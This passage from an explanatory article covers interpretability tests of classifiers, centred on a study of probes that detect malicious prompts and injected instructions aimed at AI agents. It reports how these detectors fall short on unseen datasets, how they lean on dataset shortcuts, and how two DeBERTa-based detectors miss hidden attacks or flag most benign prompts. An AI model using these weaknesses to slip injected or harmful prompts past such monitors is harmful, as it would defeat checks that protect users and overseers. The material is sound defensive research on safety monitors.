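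Deleting random tokens was also an important comparison, because it was enough to ruin the classification for one class of web request. Without that comparison, researchers would naturally have attributed the failure to whichever feature they were studying.

Deleting words tests whether the classifier relies on those words, but not whether it relies on the feature, because the same words also activate many other features. Testing the feature requires changing its activation while keeping the text the same.

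### Datasets that the classifier has never seen

The formatting, length or style of a whole dataset can also provide natural cues. Fomin (2026) studied this in *When Benchmarks Lie*, using classifiers that detect malicious prompts, such as requests for harmful information or hidden instructions meant to hijack an AI agent. Fomin combined 18 datasets totaling 105,000 prompts, ran the prompts through ordinary language models, and trained linear classifiers on the activations at each prompt's last token.

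Fomin tested the classifiers in two ways. The usual test holds back some prompts from every dataset. The stricter test leaves out one whole dataset, trains on the others, and then tests on the missing one. The table shows the AUC, which is the probability that a random malicious prompt gets a higher score than a random benign one:

| Model | Some prompts held back | Whole dataset left out |
|---|---|---|
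| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

Scores were nearly perfect on familiar datasets but about 8 to 17 points lower on unfamiliar ones. Llama's accuracy fell from 99% to 83% on emails from the company Enron, all of which were benign.

Many of the datasets contained only malicious or only benign prompts, so recognising the dataset was enough to know the label. A classifier trained to identify a prompt's dataset was right 89% of the time using Llama's raw activations and 97% of the time using SAE features. But single-class datasets can't explain the whole drop in accuracy, because accuracy also fell from 94.5% to 69.1% on a dataset that was half malicious and half benign.

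Some of the loss may come from missing training examples rather than shortcuts. If only one dataset contains a certain kind of attack, leaving that dataset out removes every example of the attack from the training data. The stricter test measures the two effects together.

To find out which features depend on a particular dataset, Fomin retrained the classifier without each dataset in turn and checked how much of a feature's weight remained:

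r_j = smallest value of (w_j without dataset i) / w_j

Suppose a feature has a weight of 2.0 when the classifier trains on all the datasets, 1.9 without dataset 1, and 0.1 without dataset 2. Its retention r_j is 0.05, so nearly all of its weight depends on dataset 2. Fomin called a feature a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5.

By this definition, 14 of the 50 SAE features with the largest weights in the Llama classifier were shortcuts. Six of the 14 were also at least 1.5 times as likely to be active on malicious prompts as on benign ones. A ranking by class differences could easily select these six without showing that they depend on one dataset. Lowering the cut-off to 0.3 reduces the share of shortcuts from 28% to 14%, and raising it to 0.7 increases the share to 56%.

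A good feature can have low retention. A feature for tool calls, the commands an AI agent uses to operate other software, could lose its weight because only one dataset contains attacks on such agents, but it would still be a sensible way to detect those attacks. Weight can also move between two features that carry the same information, so one can appear unstable even though the classifier uses the same cue throughout.

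Fomin's attempts to remove the shortcuts show how hard they are to separate from the topic. Disabling the 14 features changed the AUC by only 0.1 points, because other features compensated. Fomin therefore doesn't claim that the 14 features cause the gap.

In another experiment, Fomin removed the 16 directions in the activations that best identified the source of a prompt. Accuracy on unfamiliar datasets fell by 1.75 points, although it rose by 21 points on one dataset and fell by 34 on another. Removing random directions made almost no difference. If the 16 directions carried only shortcuts, removing them should have improved accuracy. They seem to carry information about both the source and the danger of a prompt, so a single unit could be partly a shortcut and partly a topic unit.

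These classifiers used the activations of language models that Fomin had not fine-tuned for the task. The closest evidence about fine-tuned classifiers comes from two detectors based on DeBERTa, a relative of BERT. One caught only 8% of attacks hidden in data such as emails. The other caught 99.8% of malicious prompts but also flagged 82% of benign ones. Either would look reliable on a test set containing only the class it usually predicts. Differences in what their developers meant by "malicious" may explain some of the errors.

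### From a ranking to a claim about reliance

A signature can suggest where to look for a shortcut. The following steps turn that suggestion into a claim that others can check:

1. Write down the claim before testing it, including the class and the cue. An example is "The classifier uses the agency tag to label items as business."
2. Rank the units on texts that the classifier did not train on. Compare the class with the other classes, and keep only units that remain in the signature when the sample changes.
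3. Calculate each unit's contribution to the gap between the scores, and set aside units that are active but contribute almost nothing.
4. Run the same texts through the base model. Note which units were already selective, which ones shifted on every class, and which ones became selective during fine-tuning.
5. Make pairs of texts that differ only in the cue, and measure how much each unit responds. Include texts of both classes.
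6. Compare the labels within each pair. If adding the tag to sport items doesn't move any of them towards business, stop here, because the classifier does not rely on the tag in these texts.
7. Leave the cue in the text and patch the responsive units with their values from the version without it. The labels should change back, and random changes of the same size should have less effect.
8. Repeat the tests on a dataset from a source that played no part in training or in choosing the units.
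9. Report the size of the effect and the texts it applies to. A supported claim might read: "Adding the tag moves 30% of sport items into business, and patching eight units reverses two thirds of those changes."
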